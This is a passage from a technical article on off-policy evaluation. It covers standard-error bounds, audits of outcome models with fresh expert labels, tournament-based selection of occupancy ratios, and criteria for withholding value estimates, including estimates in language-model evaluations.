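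$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[w^2\mathbf 1_T\big]=\frac{P_\pi(T)^2}{P_\mu(T)}\,(1+\chi^2_T),$$

where χ²<sub>*T*</sub> is the chi-square divergence within *T*. The variance of a weighted outcome is at least the mean of *w*² times the outcome noise. Keeping only the part inside *T*, where the noise has a standard deviation of at least σ<sub>*T*</sub>, leads to

$$\text{standard error}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n}\ \times\ \frac{P_\pi(T)}{\sqrt{P_\mu(T)}}\ \times\ \sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}.$$

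The second factor measures how rarely the logged data fall in the region (coverage), and the third measures how differently the two policies behave there (mismatch). The table assumes 1,000 logged items and outcome noise of at least 0.5 for the dose example.

| Target centre | Coverage | Coverage factor | Mismatch factor | Lower bound on standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 1.05 | 1.35 | 0.022 |
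| 2 | 36% | 1.50 | 2.96 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 9% | 3.04 | 8.77 | 0.42 |

Most of the increase in standard error comes from the mismatch. The coverage factor is 1.08 at the recommended minimum coverage of 70%, compared with 0.95 when the logs come from the target policy itself, so coverage just below the threshold does little harm on its own. When Landesberg and Narayan compared several language models, the one whose standard error increased most, about 60-fold, had 49% coverage, which gives a coverage factor of only 1.3. Low coverage is probably best read as a sign that the mismatch is also large.

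High coverage can also mislead. Suppose the logged doses have the same centre as the target's but half the standard deviation. Coverage is then 99.9%, but the mean squared weight is infinite, because the logs almost never contain the target's more extreme doses. The same could happen with language models if the logs came from a model set to produce only its most predictable text.

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that no amount of weight stabilisation can bring the standard error below the bound, but their proof uses the true weights. Smoother weights can have a much smaller standard error in exchange for bias. At a distance of 3, the outcome noise passed on by the linear weights would be only 0.05, well under the bound of 0.42. If the context and action completely determine the outcome, σ<sub>*T*</sub> is zero and the bound gives no information.

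### An audit with fresh labels

None of these tests can detect a change in outcomes after logging. To detect one, the analyst needs some outcomes from the target policy. If that policy is a language model, she can generate new responses and pay experts to label a few of them.

Landesberg and Narayan's audit tests an outcome model rather than weights. Their model turns the score of a cheap automatic judge into a predicted expert label, and they fit it on labelled responses from the logging policy. Averaging its predictions over new responses from the target gives a value estimate whose error is exactly

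$$V(\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat q]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[y-\hat q].$$

The analyst labels 50 to 200 of the target policy's responses, subtracts the prediction from each label, and uses a *t*-test to check whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, she should either refit the model with labels from the target policy or stop reporting absolute values for that policy. Adding the average difference to the estimate would also correct the mean, but the paper recommends refitting.

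The same labels can test a set of weights. The average prediction plus the average difference estimates the policy value without weights. If a weighted estimate lies well outside the confidence interval of this unweighted estimate, something is wrong with the weights or the logged outcomes.

In the example where B's success rate fell from 1 to 0.5 after logging, a model fitted to the log predicts 1 for every B. In 100 fresh trials of the target policy, about 80 are Bs and half of those fail, so the average difference between outcome and prediction is −0.4, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected estimate is the correct value, 0.4, while the true weights still give 0.8.

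A small audit can miss a moderate bias. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.02, so even an average difference of zero is consistent with a bias of up to 0.04 either way. The analyst should report that interval instead of just saying the model passed. Errors can also cancel, for example if the predictions are too high for long answers and too low for short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the average difference in each tenth of the data when this matters. In medicine, a fresh label means treating a patient under the new policy, so the audit amounts to a small trial.

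### Choosing among estimators for sequences

For a single decision, the analyst can at least rank candidate weights by their held-out Riesz loss. For a sequence of decisions, she can't compute that loss without deploying the target policy. Van der Laan and Kallus add that there are no observed labels to compare with predicted occupancy ratios.

Value functions can be checked against observed outcomes, but the obvious loss, the average squared gap between *Q*(*X*) and *y* + γ*Q*(*X*⁺), can rank candidates wrongly. Because the next state is random, this loss equals the squared error in the one-step equation plus the variance of *y* + γ*Q*(*X*⁺), which differs between candidates.

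For example, suppose a starting state gives no outcome and leads with equal probability to one of two final states, with outcomes of 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The true values are 0.45 for the start and 0 and 1 for the final states. If half the records come from the start, these values give an average loss of 0.101 over all records. Changing the final values to 0.22 and 0.78 lowers the loss to 0.056, although the new values are wrong. As with DualDICE, the analyst can't simply remove the variance, because each record normally has only one next state.

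*Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) proposed comparing the candidate occupancy ratios *w*₁, …, *w*<sub>*M*</sub> with one another.

1. For each pair of candidates, use log(*w*<sub>*a*</sub>/*w*<sub>*b*</sub>) as a critic and compute how far *w*<sub>*a*</sub> violates the balance equation for it.
2. Subtract a penalty of (1 − γ)/4 times the average squared difference between √*w*<sub>*a*</sub> and √*w*<sub>*b*</sub>.
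3. Take the largest result over all *b* as the score of *w*<sub>*a*</sub>, and choose the candidate with the lowest score.

If *w*<sub>*b*</sub> is the true ratio, the violation is at least 1 − γ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between *w*<sub>*a*</sub> and the truth, so any error in *w*<sub>*a*</sub> shows up in the comparison. The analyst doesn't know which candidate is closest to the truth, so they compare each one with all the others. The penalty limits the damage from comparisons with very poor candidates. Each score is an average over held-out records, so the analyst doesn't need to fit another model.

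The misleading weights of 1.025 for idle users and 0.9 for active ones satisfied the balance equation for every function of the state. In a tournament against the true ratios, they score 1.65 and the true ratios score 0. But if the only other candidate is a constant weight of 1, every critic is a function of the state, so the misleading weights score 0 and win. The winner is only the best of the available candidates, and a low score doesn't show that its weights are good.

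The guarantee is also relative to the best candidate. The chosen ratio's error is at most C/(1 − γ) times the sum of the best candidate's error and a sampling term, where C is a constant. The sampling term grows very slowly with the number of candidates.

For value functions, the critics are the differences between candidates. One version uses the log without weighting, but its guarantee requires a condition relating the target policy's transitions to the logged data, and that condition may fail under distribution shift. Another version weights the records by an estimated occupancy ratio, which removes the condition but makes the choice of candidate depend on the ratio. van der Laan and colleagues recommend discarding ratios whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the log, then making the chosen weights less extreme by raising them to a power below 1.

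They compared both versions with two other selection methods. One chooses by squared one-step error, and the other, LSTD-Tournament (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), uses the candidate value functions themselves as critics. The table gives the mean absolute error of the chosen policy value with 3,200 validation records. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot, and DeepOPE covers 220 combinations of robot, dataset and target policy.

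| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| Tournament, weighted | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalised | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared one-step error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments were much better at selection than the squared error, but good selection didn't make the estimates accurate. The DeepOPE errors are fractions of the gap between the best and worst policies, so even the lowest, 0.587, is too large for most comparisons. Weighting helped mainly when the logs included some trajectories from the target policy. Choosing more accurate occupancy ratios didn't consistently improve the value estimates.

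### When to withhold an estimate

Landesberg and Narayan set default limits for language-model evaluations of about 5,000 prompts in which a difference of 0.02 matters. They want an effective sample size of at least 30% of the log, which keeps the variance to about 3.3 times that of equal weights, and a Hill index of at least 2. Between 1 and 2 they attach a warning to the estimate, and below 1 they don't use it. They also require 70% coverage and an affinity of 0.85 between the judge's scores for the two policies. The affinity sorts the scores into bins and adds up

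$$\sum_b\sqrt{(\text{share of log in bin } b)\times(\text{share of target in bin } b)},$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap.

They report only rankings and bounds, not the absolute value, if more than 5% of the target's scores lie outside the range that has labels and the fitted predictions have levelled off at the ends of that range.

Fixed limits can reject a good estimate. If the outcome serves as the score in the two-action example, the affinity is 0.8 and the estimate fails, although exact weights give the right answer with a standard deviation of 0.05. Limits on the effective sample size and Hill index can also accept a useless one, since constant weights satisfy both. An analyst with learned weights should therefore base the decision on tests that smoothing can't satisfy, and withhold a single estimate in any of these cases:

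- The average weight on held-out data is clearly different from 1, or a classifier finds target actions with no counterpart in the log. If overlap is missing, she can report bounds instead.
- The held-out Riesz loss implies too little usable data. With outcome noise of 0.5, a standard error of 0.02 takes about 625 equally weighted items. If the log has 1,000 and the mean squared true weight is at least 10, exact weights would leave no more than 100. The estimate then depends on assumptions about how outcomes vary, and she should withhold it unless she can defend them.
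- A left-out feature is unbalanced, and the imbalance times a plausible effect on the outcome is large enough to change the decision.
- Fresh labels contradict the estimate, or outcomes may have changed since logging and there are no fresh labels.

The analyst should choose the limits for these tests before seeing the estimate, because with this many tests, anyone who dislikes a result can usually find a test that it fails.
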